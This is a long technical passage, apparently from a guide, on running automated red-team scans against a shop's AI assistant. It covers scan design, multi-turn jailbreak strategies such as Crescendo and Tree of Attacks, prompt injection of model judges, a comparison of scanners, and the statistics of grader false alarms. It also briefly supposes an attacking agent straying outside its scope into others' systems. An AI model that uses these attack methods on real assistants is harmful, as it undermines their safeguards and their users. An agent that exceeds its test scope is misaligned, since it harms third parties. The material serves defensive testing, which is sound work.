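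Some criteria need information that only the shop has. Zscaler's probe on competitors, for example, requires the company's services and the names of its rivals. The tester can also register the assistant's standard blocking message with the scanner, which then counts a matching reply as a pass. An exact match is safe, but a loose pattern could pass a reply that opens with the blocking message and then answers anyway.

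### Limits, tags and a rehearsal

The tester sets a budget of attempts, messages, money and time. A failure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the tester made. A fixed budget also makes two scans easier to compare.

Scan traffic should carry a tag so that security staff can find it in their logs and avoid treating it as a real attack. According to Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026), the company's scanner has added a header (a labelled line sent with a web request) containing a random identifier since April.

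Tags create two risks. The header's name is public, so if the shop's alarms ignore every request that carries it, an attacker can add the header and go unnoticed. The alarms should also check that the identifier belongs to a scan the shop ordered. The shop's filters should treat tagged messages like any others, or the scan will test a different system from the one customers use.

Testing the scan on a dummy target first catches many mistakes with little effort. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes two dummy targets that come with the tool. One always returns an empty reply, and the other repeats whatever it receives. Neither has any secrets to leak, so if the repeating target fails a leak probe, the grader is probably reacting to words in the attack itself. The tester should fix that before scanning the real assistant.

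### The scan loop

Once the tester has made these choices, the scan itself is a simple loop.

```
for each probe, variation, strategy and repeat in the plan:
    reset the assistant and the test data
    choose a goal that fits the probe
    write a message for that goal and apply the variation
    for turn = 1 to the strategy's message limit:
        if the budget has run out or someone has pressed stop, end the scan
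        send the message and collect the reply and any tool calls
        grade them against the written criteria
        log the message, reply, tool calls, verdict, time and versions
        if the verdict is "failure" or "error", end this attempt
        revise the message, or take the next one from the script
```

The reset between attempts is easy to overlook. If attempt 12 obtains a refund and nobody restores the order, attempt 13 may fail only because the order has no money left to refund, and the scan will wrongly credit the assistant with a pass.

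Errors need their own category. Zscaler's scanner has one for failed communication with the target. Suppose 2,000 of 8,000 attempts never reach the assistant because its server is overloaded, and 300 of the other 6,000 succeed. Counting the errors as passes would lower the attack success rate from 5% to 3.75%.

Zscaler's documentation says variations are meant to make an attack more likely to work and to keep the application's security filters from recognising it. The scanner's attacks are in English by default, but the tester can choose to have them translated into about 60 languages and scripts. In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks added attacks in languages including German, Spanish and Simplified Chinese. A shop with Spanish-speaking customers should include Spanish attacks in its scan.

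The strategy determines what happens on the last line of the loop. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* distinguishes scripted strategies, which send fixed templates, from those that use a second model to write each message in response to the target. SplxAI's documentation gives four examples:

- In One Shot with Retry, every prompt starts a new conversation with no context from earlier ones.
- In Multi Shot, every prompt also starts a new conversation, but the attacking side can use the history of earlier attempts.
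- A Delayed Attack begins with ordinary messages and introduces the hostile one later in the same conversation.
- In Tree of Attack, the attacking model looks for weaknesses in its own attacks and improves the next prompts.

These strategies test different defences. A filter that examines one message at a time may catch a single blunt request but miss a Delayed Attack, in which each message looks harmless alone. A shop that limits how many conversations each customer can have would hinder Multi Shot but not a Delayed Attack. Strands Agents advises developers to run several strategies because which one works varies by target.

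### The size of a scan

Suppose the shop plans 20 probes, 10 variations, 4 strategies and 10 repeats of each combination. The number of attempts is

$$
N = 20 \times 10 \times 4 \times 10 = 8{,}000 .
$$

If the assistant accepts 60 messages a minute and each attempt is a single message, the scan takes 133 minutes. But most strategies need more than one message per attempt. The table gives a plausible limit for each strategy, with 2,000 attempts each.

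| Strategy | Most messages per attempt | Most messages in total |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 1 | 2,000 |
| Multi Shot | 5 | 10,000 |
| Delayed Attack | 6 | 12,000 |
| Tree of Attack | 12 | 24,000 |
| All four | | 48,000 |

At 60 messages a minute, 48,000 messages take 13 hours and 20 minutes. This is an upper limit, because an attempt ends early when it succeeds.

The assistant's own speed may also slow the scan down. If each reply takes $w$ seconds, the scanner keeps $c$ conversations going at once, and the application allows $L$ messages a minute, then the actual rate per minute is

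$$
r = \min\left(L,\ \frac{60c}{w}\right).
$$

If each reply takes five seconds and the scanner runs one conversation at a time, it sends only 12 messages a minute, and the same plan takes almost three days. Running five conversations in parallel brings the rate back to 60 a minute. In its marketing sheet, Zscaler advertises thousands of simulated attacks "within hours" in one place and high-volume simulations "in minutes" in another. Both are possible, but the shop's assistant would have to answer about 267 messages a minute to finish even 8,000 single messages in half an hour.

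The plan runs each of its 800 combinations of probe, variation and strategy ten times, which gives little information about any one combination. If a combination succeeds 10% of the time, ten repeats have a 65% chance of showing at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). If it succeeds 1% of the time, that chance is below 10%. The 400 attempts in each probe are much more informative together, because if each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance of at least one success. A scan of this size can therefore show which kinds of failure are possible, but it usually cannot show that one encoding is more dangerous than another.

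The shop could instead use the same budget for, say, 20 variations with 5 repeats each. More variations are usually better for finding new weaknesses, while more repeats are better for measuring how often a known attack works. NVIDIA's garak generates 10 replies per prompt by default, which is a reasonable compromise for a first scan.

Starting with a smaller pilot is often sensible. With 3 variations and 2 repeats, the pilot takes 480 attempts, and the shop can use the rest of its budget on the probes that the system fails. It should report the two stages separately, because targeting known weak points in the second stage makes the combined success rate higher than it would be in a scan spread evenly over all the probes.

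### How the tools differ

Most of the main tools offer both fixed and model-generated attacks. They differ more in how much work the tester has to do and in what their reports contain. The versions of PyRIT and garak below date from September 2026.

| Tool | Fixed attacks | Generated or adaptive attacks | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's scanner, formerly SplxAI's | Users can upload their own prompts | A model writes each test case, drawing on a database of attacks | Pass, fail or error for each test case, with an explanation and an overall risk score |
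| PyRIT 1.1.0 (Microsoft) | Prompts that converters translate, encode or rewrite | Multi-turn methods in which a model writes the messages | Scores for each response, which the tester assembles into a report |
| AI Red Teaming Agent (Microsoft) | Curated starting prompts for each risk category | Multi-turn attacks from PyRIT | A scorecard of attack success rates by risk and technique |
| garak 0.17.0 (NVIDIA) | Sets of prompts in most probe families | Some dynamic and adaptive probes | A failure rate for each probe and detector, and a log of successful attacks |
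| Promptfoo | Test cases in configuration files | Plugins that generate attacks | Automated grades |
| Palo Alto Networks' scanner | A library of attacks, and users' own prompts | A model that converses with the target | A risk score from 0 to 100, with conversations in which the attack succeeded |

Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* is a toolkit for specialists, who choose the objectives, targets and scoring themselves. Its download page lists version 1.1.0 as the current release, which *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates to 4 September 2026. Version 1.0.0, released in July, changed how PyRIT stores conversations, so teams have to convert older results before comparing them with new ones. The AI Red Teaming Agent is a service that runs some of PyRIT's attacks. It is easier to start with but covers less. In December 2025, its tests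 for data leaks and prohibited actions used only single messages in English.

NVIDIA's garak needs little preparation. By default it runs all its probes, each with its recommended detectors. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists three releases in 2026, the latest in September, and says garak's scores alone are not enough for a decision to release a product. A probe described as "adaptive" can still use a weak attacker. In version 0.15.0, from May, one adaptive probe used a modified GPT-2, a 2019 model, as its attacker, and NVIDIA called that probe a prototype. That attacker would be much weaker than a current model that plans a conversation over twelve messages.

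Promptfoo uses configuration files to specify the target and the tests, which makes a scan easy to repeat, according to Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a rival tool, and argue that PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo all leave operators with too much coding and manual analysis.

A fixed library sends the same messages every time, so it is better for comparing two versions of the assistant, but it becomes outdated, as safety benchmarks do. An adaptive attacker is more likely to find something new, but Zscaler warns that the same version of a probe may produce different attacks when rerun. If the failure rate falls from 4% to 3% after a repair, the repair may have worked or the second set of attacks may have been weaker. The shop can avoid much of this problem by adding successful adaptive attacks to a fixed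 set, which both Zscaler's and Palo Alto's scanners can run.

Zscaler's scanner lets users change a result from failed to passed, mark a failure as an accepted risk, and leave individual test cases out of the report. There are good reasons to do this, such as correcting a grader's mistake. But a customer who receives only the PDF cannot see what the company removed, and should ask for the full export of test cases.

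Microsoft advises users to review results for false positives before acting on them, but its cloud service removes the hostile inputs from the results to protect staff from harmful material. Without those inputs, reviewers will find some verdicts hard to check. Palo Alto Networks gives an overall risk score for both its library scans and its adaptive scans. The adaptive score depends on how many of the goals the attacker chose for itself succeeded and how many techniques they required, so scores from the two types of scan are not necessarily comparable.

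### An assessment run by an agent

Dreadnode's tool automates more of the process by using an AI agent to plan and run the scan. Dheekonda and colleagues used it to test Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025. The operator described the objectives in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, wrote and ran the scripts, and classified the results. It pursued 68 goals, such as producing malicious software or biased text, with three methods. One was Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. The other two, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, have a model refine several versions of an attack and abandon the weak ones. The agent completed 674 attacks in about three hours, and Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%.

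The paper's breakdown supports a lower figure. It classifies 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the paper's count of 573 "findings", which includes low-severity results with scores as low as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are 421 full and partial jailbreaks and also 421 findings of medium severity or higher, so the remaining 152 low-severity findings appear to be refusals that scored just high enough to count. If so, the agent succeeded in about 60% of its attacks, or 62% including partial successes.

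The results for individual methods do not fit the 85% either. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo and for Graph of Attacks, and 96% for Tree of Attacks. No average of these rates can be as low as 85%, so they must have been calculated differently. They may be the share of goals that each method achieved at least once.

Each attack was also a search over multiple trials. The agent made 7,727 trials in all, between 11 and 12 per attack on average, and obtained one full jailbreak for every 19 trials. The 85% is therefore not comparable with another scanner's success rate per message. The low success rate per trial does not make the model safe, since a real attacker can search too.

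The target was a bare model, so the assessment shows little about how the same model would behave behind a shop's filters and permissions. One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so an error about what counts as success could have affected both jobs. The assessment also didn't include a comparison with human experts, although the paper's title refers to a reduction "from weeks to hours". Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the scan was quick partly because it used a limited set of attacks and goals, and say their full assessments take days.

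The case shows that an operator can run several thousand trials without writing any code. Checking the results is harder, and the gap between 85% and 60% shows why someone has to do it.

### Where people are needed

The best evidence for automation that Dheekonda and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by Mulla and colleagues of 214,271 attack attempts on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. When the goal is clearly stated, a company should expect a machine to be faster and more persistent than a person. But these challenges came with goals already set, and in a real deployment, deciding what the attacker should try to achieve is much of the work.

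When Microsoft introduced PyRIT in 2024, it wrote that automation "is needed for scaling but is not a replacement for manual probing". Its red team used automation for routine tasks and to identify areas that deserved closer attention. This division of labour still makes sense, even though attacking models are much better now.

People are most useful before the scan, when they choose the goals. A standard refund probe checks whether a shop's assistant will approve a refund. Someone who knows the shop may notice that employees treat a chat transcript as proof of what the company promised. A customer could get the assistant to write a generous promise, take the transcript to a human employee and collect the money without the refund tool running. A scanner can test for this once someone has described it, but it is unlikely to come up with a goal that depends on the habits of the shop's staff.

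People are also better able to find failures that involve several systems. The shop's penetration tester might combine a fake review with a weak password reset, or log in as two customers to look for the kind of fault that Asana had. A scanner that only exchanges messages with the assistant will not find these failures.

Someone must also read the failures. If 3% of the 8,000 attempts fail, checking the 240 transcripts at three minutes each takes 12 hours, nearly as long as the scan itself. Reviewers can save time by grouping similar transcripts, but they should read at least one from every group, and some of the passes too. Rubinlake advises companies against blocking software releases automatically based on PyRIT's scores, because the scores vary between runs and include false positives. It suggests running scans nightly or before a release and having a security engineer review the findings.

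How much testing a system needs depends on what it does. For an assistant that only answers questions from public documents, an automated scan and a few hours of review may be enough. If the assistant can pay refunds or read customers' records, the shop should also pay specialists to pursue a few serious attack goals by hand. An assistant that gives medical or legal advice needs testers with the relevant knowledge, because a general security tester may not recognise a dangerous answer.

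### Keeping a scan within its scope

A scan of an assistant with tools can cause harm outside the test. If an attack gets the assistant to send an email, a real person may receive it. The attacker can also cause trouble if it is an agent that writes and runs its own code, such as Dreadnode's. It may misread its objective, or follow a link in a reply and start testing a system that belongs to someone else. A prompt instruction to stay within scope has the same weaknesses as the shop's system instructions, so the environment has to enforce the limits.

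For the shop, the copy and the scanner should run on a network that blocks every outside connection except those on a short list, such as the one to the model provider. The test accounts should have passwords and keys that work nowhere else. Stand-ins should replace the payment and email services and record what the assistant tried to do. Before the scan starts, the tester should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the environment and confirm that the connection fails. The stop control should cut the network connection and cancel the keys, because an agent may have started other programs that would keep running after the main one ends.

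Isolation makes a scan less realistic. Microsoft says that its mock tools can supply synthetic data but cannot imitate a real tool's behaviour, and that it restrains its attacks because it lacks a completely locked-down test environment. Restrained attacks are safer to run, but passing them is weaker evidence that a system is secure. The shop can attack its own copy more aggressively if the stand-in payment service behaves like the real one, including its refund limits and error messages.

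Rubinlake recommends keeping PyRIT's records in an isolated environment with access controls, since they contain harmful prompts, the replies to them and possibly leaked data. The shop's records would include tested ways to break its assistant, so it should restrict access to them at least until it has repaired the faults.

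## Grading the responses and counting failures

The shop's scan of 8,000 attempts ends with a verdict on every attempt, and some of the verdicts are wrong. The scanner uses the verdicts to calculate an attack success rate, which *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most prominent of a scanner's summary figures. If real successes are rare, most of the reported findings can be false alarms even when the grader is fairly accurate. A scan this large will also probably find at least one real failure even if the system fails only once in several thousand attempts.

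### Four kinds of grader

Text matching, the grading method that takes the least compute, searches each reply for particular words or patterns. It always grades the same reply the same way, and anyone can see why. But a rule that flags the phrase "your refund is approved" will also flag "I can't confirm that your refund is approved", and it will miss "the money is on its way". Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with their own red-teaming tool in *Agentic Security*, a review of tools for automated penetration testing. The tool reported many successful jailbreaks, but when they read the transcripts, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

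A model judge is a second language model that receives the request, the reply and the criteria for success. It can detect a promise however the assistant words it, but its verdict may depend on its own instructions or on the style of the reply. It may also follow instructions addressed to it in the reply, which is a form of prompt injection. Noumi and colleagues recommend clearly marking the reply as data, but this is only a partial defence.

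Human reviewers are slow and, like model judges, need a grading rule. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a large test of model judges from March 2026, people scored replies from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or above as harmful. They scored the tested model's willingness to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not have run. A security team that cares only about usable code would have labelled some of these replies differently.

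A direct check tests whether something happened, regardless of how the response is worded. One example is comparing the refund ledger before and after an attempt. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, used checks of this kind on AI agents that attacked a deliberately vulnerable server. One check was whether a password-guessing tool had reported a valid login.

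| Grader | Suits | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Fixed phrases, standard refusals | A refusal that quotes the request | The same meaning in other words |
| Model judge | Promises, advice, tone | A harmless reply that sounds harmful | A harmful reply in an unfamiliar style |
| Human review | Disputed or serious cases | A reply that falls under a vague rule | A detail outside the reviewer's expertise |
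| Direct check | Payments, leaks of planted data, forbidden actions | A legitimate test payment that someone forgot to exclude | Harm that leaves no record |

The shop should use direct checks for refunds and customer records, where mistakes are expensive and the evidence is clear. Its records won't show whether the assistant insulted someone or invented a returns policy, so those probes need a model judge, and people should read at least a sample of its verdicts.

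Model judges also did better than text matching in tests of actual scanners. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran four free scanners, including garak and PyRIT, against four models and labelled more than a thousand replies by hand (*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, 2024). The scanners with model judges were the most reliable. The error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37% for garak, which then relied on text matching. Those versions are two years old, and garak's developers now evaluate their graders themselves. The documentation page *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a January 2026 evaluation of 38 graders.

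Graders can also combine several kinds of check. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used word rules along with checks on the meaning of a reply and on the model's behaviour. They report that detection was 89% accurate and that the check on meaning caught failures the word rules missed. Whether 89% is good enough depends on how often attacks succeed.

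### Why most alarms can be false

*Sensitivity* is the share of successful attacks that the grader flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed attacks that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged attacks that succeeded, so it matters most to someone reading a list of findings.

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. The grader flags an attempt in two cases. Either the attack succeeded and the grader noticed, which has probability $ps$, or the attack failed and the grader made a mistake, which has probability $(1-p)f$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged attack succeeded:

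$$
\text{precision} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{success})\,P(\text{success})}{P(\text{flag})} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.
$$

Suppose 1% of the shop's 8,000 attempts really succeed, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Attack failed | 396 | 7,524 | 7,920 |
| Total | 468 | 7,532 | 8,000 |

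Of the 468 responses flagged as successful attacks, 72 are real, a precision of about 15%. The scanner would report a success rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate of 1%. False alarms outnumber real findings because 99 attacks fail for every one that succeeds, so a small error rate on the failures produces more flags than a high detection rate on the successes. To raise precision to 50% without losing sensitivity, the shop would need a grader with a false-positive rate of about 0.9%.

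Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this. The grader in the table is 95% accurate, but a useless grader that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT warns that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other.

A grader's published precision may not hold for the shop's scan either. On a test set with equal numbers of successful and failed attacks, the same grader would have a precision of 95%. The buyer should therefore ask for its sensitivity and false-positive rate and calculate the precision for the success rate they expect. Both rates can also change when the grader is used on a new target or a new kind of attack.

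Noumi and colleagues make a stronger claim about the text-matching graders that most red-teaming tools use by default. They assume that these graders have a sensitivity of roughly 90%. They set the false-positive rate at 30% because modern models' harmless replies constantly contain the patterns these graders look for, such as an agreeable opening or a numbered list. If 5% of attacks succeed, precision is then about 14%, and six of every seven reported jailbreaks are false. The paper's discussion calls these figures "illustrative, not measured", so they show how bad the problem would be with such a grader but aren't evidence that garak's or PyRIT's current graders perform that way.

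### Adding another grader

Noumi and colleagues suggest sending every flagged reply to a second grader and keeping only those that both flag. If the two make independent errors, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. In their example, a second grader with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate raises precision from 14% to 57%.

In the shop's scan, the same second judge would keep about 61 of the 72 real findings and 40 of the 396 false alarms. Precision would rise to about 61%, and at three minutes per transcript, a reviewer would need about five hours instead of 23. However, the reviewer would miss 11 more real findings. That may be acceptable for a probe about competitors, where one example is enough to show the weakness, but not for one that gets the system to leak addresses.

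The improvement depends on the second judge making different mistakes from the first. Two prompts to the same model will tend to fail on the same replies, and if they always do, the second adds nothing. For the second judge, Noumi and colleagues recommend a different provider's model or a different kind of evidence, such as a rule-based check. In their own product, the second stage was still a simple rule-based scorer, so they had not yet achieved the gain they describe.

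### How reliable are model judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges than most earlier tests. The researchers attacked four open models with requests from a standard benchmark, both plain and with several kinds of jailbreak, and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four judges used in other safety studies on a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. One judge scored as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not solve the problem.

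A judge would probably grade far more than half of a whole scan correctly, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and left the replies most likely to confuse a judge. But the list of findings contains only flagged replies, so the results are still alarming for anyone who acts on that list without reading the transcripts.

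The human reviewers' labels also suggest that the original judge had poor precision. The paper's totals are inconsistent, so the share of flagged replies that reviewers considered harmful could be either 22% or 78%. The lower figure fits better with the paper's description of the labels, in which the most harmless score was the most common.

Agreement between judges was little evidence that they were right, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%. This makes the benchmark cleaner but leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognise. If the shop restricted its test in the same way, it might drop the probe for invented promises because the promises are vague, although a vague promise can still lead to a dispute with a customer.

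Judges can miss real failures too. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that just changing the style of replies could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. A rise that large would cut the sensitivity of the shop's grader from 90% to 66%, and it would flag about 53 of the 80 successes instead of 72. When the researchers altered replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe. The result about style matters more here because an ordinary shop assistant's replies aren't written to deceive a grader.

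*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of attacks on model judges, found that a judge's resistance to attack depended heavily on the prompt template and on which model did the judging. If the shop changes either one between two scans, a difference in the failure counts may come from the judge rather than the system being tested.

A grader is also more likely to raise a false alarm when it gives more verdicts per attempt. If it checks twelve replies in a conversation, with a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same effect on a larger scale in Best-of-N, an attack that tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random spelling changes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected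 for the judge's precision.

False alarms can also hide real failures. In a post on testing PyRIT's graders, Microsoft (2026) explains that a "true" verdict immediately ends a multi-message attack. If the verdict on the third message is wrong, the attacker never sends the fourth, which might have worked. The shop could let the conversation continue after the first flag, or have a stricter judge confirm the flag before ending the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request, because just one may be poor evidence of a jailbreak.

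To check its grader, the shop needs human labels for replies from its own assistant. Reading the flagged replies gives the precision, but sensitivity is harder to measure. Only eight of the 7,532 unflagged attempts in the example were real successes, so a reviewer who read 300 of them at random would probably find none. The shop can test sensitivity more efficiently by writing 100 replies that clearly break the rules, in varied styles, and counting how many the grader flags. This will reveal a grader that misses obvious failures, although the written replies will not exactly match the assistant's real ones.

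### Replies that nobody could score

A grader cannot judge some attempts, perhaps because the connection failed or the model's provider blocked the reply. The loop described in the previous section counts these errors separately. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT recorded both these errors and some half-compliant replies as failed attacks, and they argue that the harm goes beyond making the results less precise.

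Noumi and colleagues reason that a provider's filter is more likely to block a reply when the attack is working. Suppose 20% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones produce something the grader cannot score. Counting all of these as failed attacks lowers the grader's effective sensitivity from 90% to 72%, while its false-positive rate barely changes, from 5% to 4.75%. The assistant looks safer, and the attempts missing from the findings are disproportionately the ones that worked. The argument is plausible, but Noumi and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. It can also be overstated, since a blocked reply never reaches the customer. The shop should check where the block happened before deciding whether its defence worked.

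An early draft of Erdem's study, for example, counted server errors as refusals. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4, one of the attacking models, had refused to continue in 42% of its runs. A full check of the logs showed that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from an overloaded server. Anyone who relied on the draft would have wrongly attributed these errors to the model's safety training.

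### At least one failure

Many scan reports state that a system "failed", meaning that at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$
P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n .
$$

| True success rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 8,000 attempts |
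|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

In a scan of 8,000 attempts, a system that resists 999 attacks out of 1,000 is nearly certain to fail at least once, and one that resists 9,999 out of 10,000 is still slightly more likely to fail than not. A pass-or-fail result from a scan of this size therefore barely distinguishes a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% from one with a rate of 10%, although attacks succeed a hundred times as often against the system with the higher rate.

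The failure still matters. If the one successful attack pays out $10,000, an attacker needs to find it only once and can then use it again. The shop needs both the transcript and the rate to understand what went wrong and how hard the attack was to find.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result says nothing about the next. Neither is quite true. If the attempts are independent but have different chances, the formula becomes

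$$
P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).
$$

This is easy to correct, but dependence between attempts is more serious. If the ten repeats of each combination in the shop's plan always succeed or fail together, the scan has only 800 independent tests. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing at least one failure then falls from almost 100% to 55%.

Attempts also depend on one another when an attacker adapts, because it builds later attempts on earlier refusals. Account suspensions create dependence too, since every later attempt from a suspended account fails. The formula is still useful for judging how much of a result a large number of attempts can explain, but it isn't accurate enough to predict a particular scan's result to the nearest percentage point.

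### Repeating the same attack

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the chance of success differs between attacks in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They generated 384 attacks and ran each 50 times against a simulated application. Many almost never worked and others worked fairly often, so no single value of $p$ described them all. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, played the target and judged the replies. Shared blind spots could therefore have affected the exact rates, which makes the spread between attacks more convincing than any individual figure.

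Freenor and colleagues point out that trying each attack once gives a fair estimate of the average success rate. It doesn't reliably show which attacks are dangerous, because a weak attack sometimes succeeds by chance and a strong one sometimes fails. They tested this by having a model study pairs of similar attacks, one more successful than the other, and use the differences to improve the attack generator. The generator improved more when the pairs came from repeated trials than when they came from single tries.

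The average also doesn't show how easily an attacker could break the system. Imagine one assistant on which every attack works 1% of the time, and another on which one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Both have an average success rate of 1%. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen attack a hundred times has a 63% chance of breaking the first assistant but only a 1% chance of breaking the second. However, an attacker who finds a working attack on the second assistant can break it every time. The second assistant is also much easier to repair, because its developers can reproduce the fault.

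Erdem's study shows how unreliable a single run can be. Four AI models each made 100 attempts to break into three services on a server whose weaknesses stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a Qwen coding model in 25. A company that ran Gemini and Qwen once each would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no difference between them, because both would succeed or both would fail. The experiment measured the attackers and did not test how well an AI application would resist them.

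Even 100 runs leave considerable uncertainty. Erdem used Wilson intervals, a standard margin of error for percentages, which extended about ten points either side of rates near 50%. Claude's 61 and GPT-4o-mini's 56 are therefore too close to rank. The comparison also has two problems that more runs would not have corrected. The server overload cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and Claude ran at a higher temperature than the other models because the test software did not set one.

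### Time to first failure

The time to first failure follows from the same formula. If the scanner makes $r$ attempts a minute, it has made $rt$ attempts after $t$ minutes. For small $p$, the chance that none has succeeded is

$$
(1-p)^{rt} \approx e^{-prt}.
$$

The median is the time at which this chance reaches one half. Setting $e^{-prt} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$
t_{\text{median}} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{rp}, \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.693 .
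$$

If attacks on the shop's assistant succeed 0.1% of the time, the median time to first failure is about 11.6 minutes at 60 attempts a minute, 58 minutes at 12 a minute, and 2.6 minutes at 267 a minute. The assistant is equally secure in all three cases. Doubling the scan speed shortens the time as much as doubling the success rate would, so the time to first failure can't show how weak the target is unless the scan speed is also reported.

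The order of the probes can matter even more. Suppose 19 of the shop's 20 probes never succeed and the other succeeds on 2% of attempts, which again averages to 0.1%. Each probe makes 400 attempts, which takes 6 minutes 40 seconds at 60 attempts a minute. If the scanner runs the successful probe first, the median time to first failure is 35 seconds. If it runs that probe last, the median is about two hours and seven minutes. If it mixes attempts from all the probes in random order, the median is about 11.6 minutes. A vendor that runs its most effective attacks first, which is a sensible way to find faults, will report a shorter time to first failure than one that runs its probes alphabetically.

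Grading errors also shorten the measured time to first failure. With the grader from the earlier example, a true success rate of 1% and 60 attempts a minute, the median time to the first real success would be 69 seconds, but the median time to the first flagged attempt would be 12 seconds. Even if the assistant never failed, the grader would produce its first false alarm after about 14 seconds, so a time to first failure is meaningful only if someone has confirmed that the failure was real.

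The speed of the surrounding software also affects the measured time. In a typical run of Erdem's experiment, the attacking model's processing took between 4.5% and 31% of the total time, depending on the model. Most of the rest was spent running security tools, one of which often hit its five-minute limit. Counting attempts instead of minutes avoids this problem, and dividing $\ln 2$ by $p$ gives the median number of attempts. Reports are therefore much easier to compare if they give the probe order and the number of attempts before the first confirmed failure, rather than only minutes.

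Some scans end without a failure and so have no time to failure. If a company leaves these out when it calculates a median over many systems, the median will be too short. It should count these systems as having lasted at least as long as the scan.

### When nothing fails

A scan with no successes does not show that the success rate is zero. Suppose all 300 attempts in a small scan fail. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, set the chance of 300 failures to 5%:

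$$
(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

For $n = 300$, $p$ is about 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence range. The true rate may well be lower, but 300 attempts with no failures have not ruled out one failure per hundred. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures. No failures in all 8,000 would lower the limit to about 0.04%.

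A grader that misses failures weakens the result. If it catches 90% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 attempts rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, but if it catches 30%, the limit rises to more than 3%.

Repeating attacks weakens the limit more. If the 300 attempts were 30 different attacks run ten times each, and an attack either always works or never does, the shop has learned no more than it would from 30 attempts, and as many as 10% of the attacks its generator could write might work. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the scan, because the calculation treats them as a random sample of some larger set. For example, a scan with no indirect injections sets no limit on how often a hostile product review would succeed.

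### Comparing two success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing rates fairly. The rates must estimate things worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and the test must measure those things properly (*measurement validity*).

One of their examples concerns two published jailbreaks with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 31% came from the computer-optimised strings of 2023 and counted a single reply to each harmful request. The 89% came from a method that varied settings such as temperature to produce 392 replies to each request. A model picked the reply most likely to be harmful, and the attempt counted as a success if that reply passed the judge. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the difference between the two rates may come largely from the number of tries.

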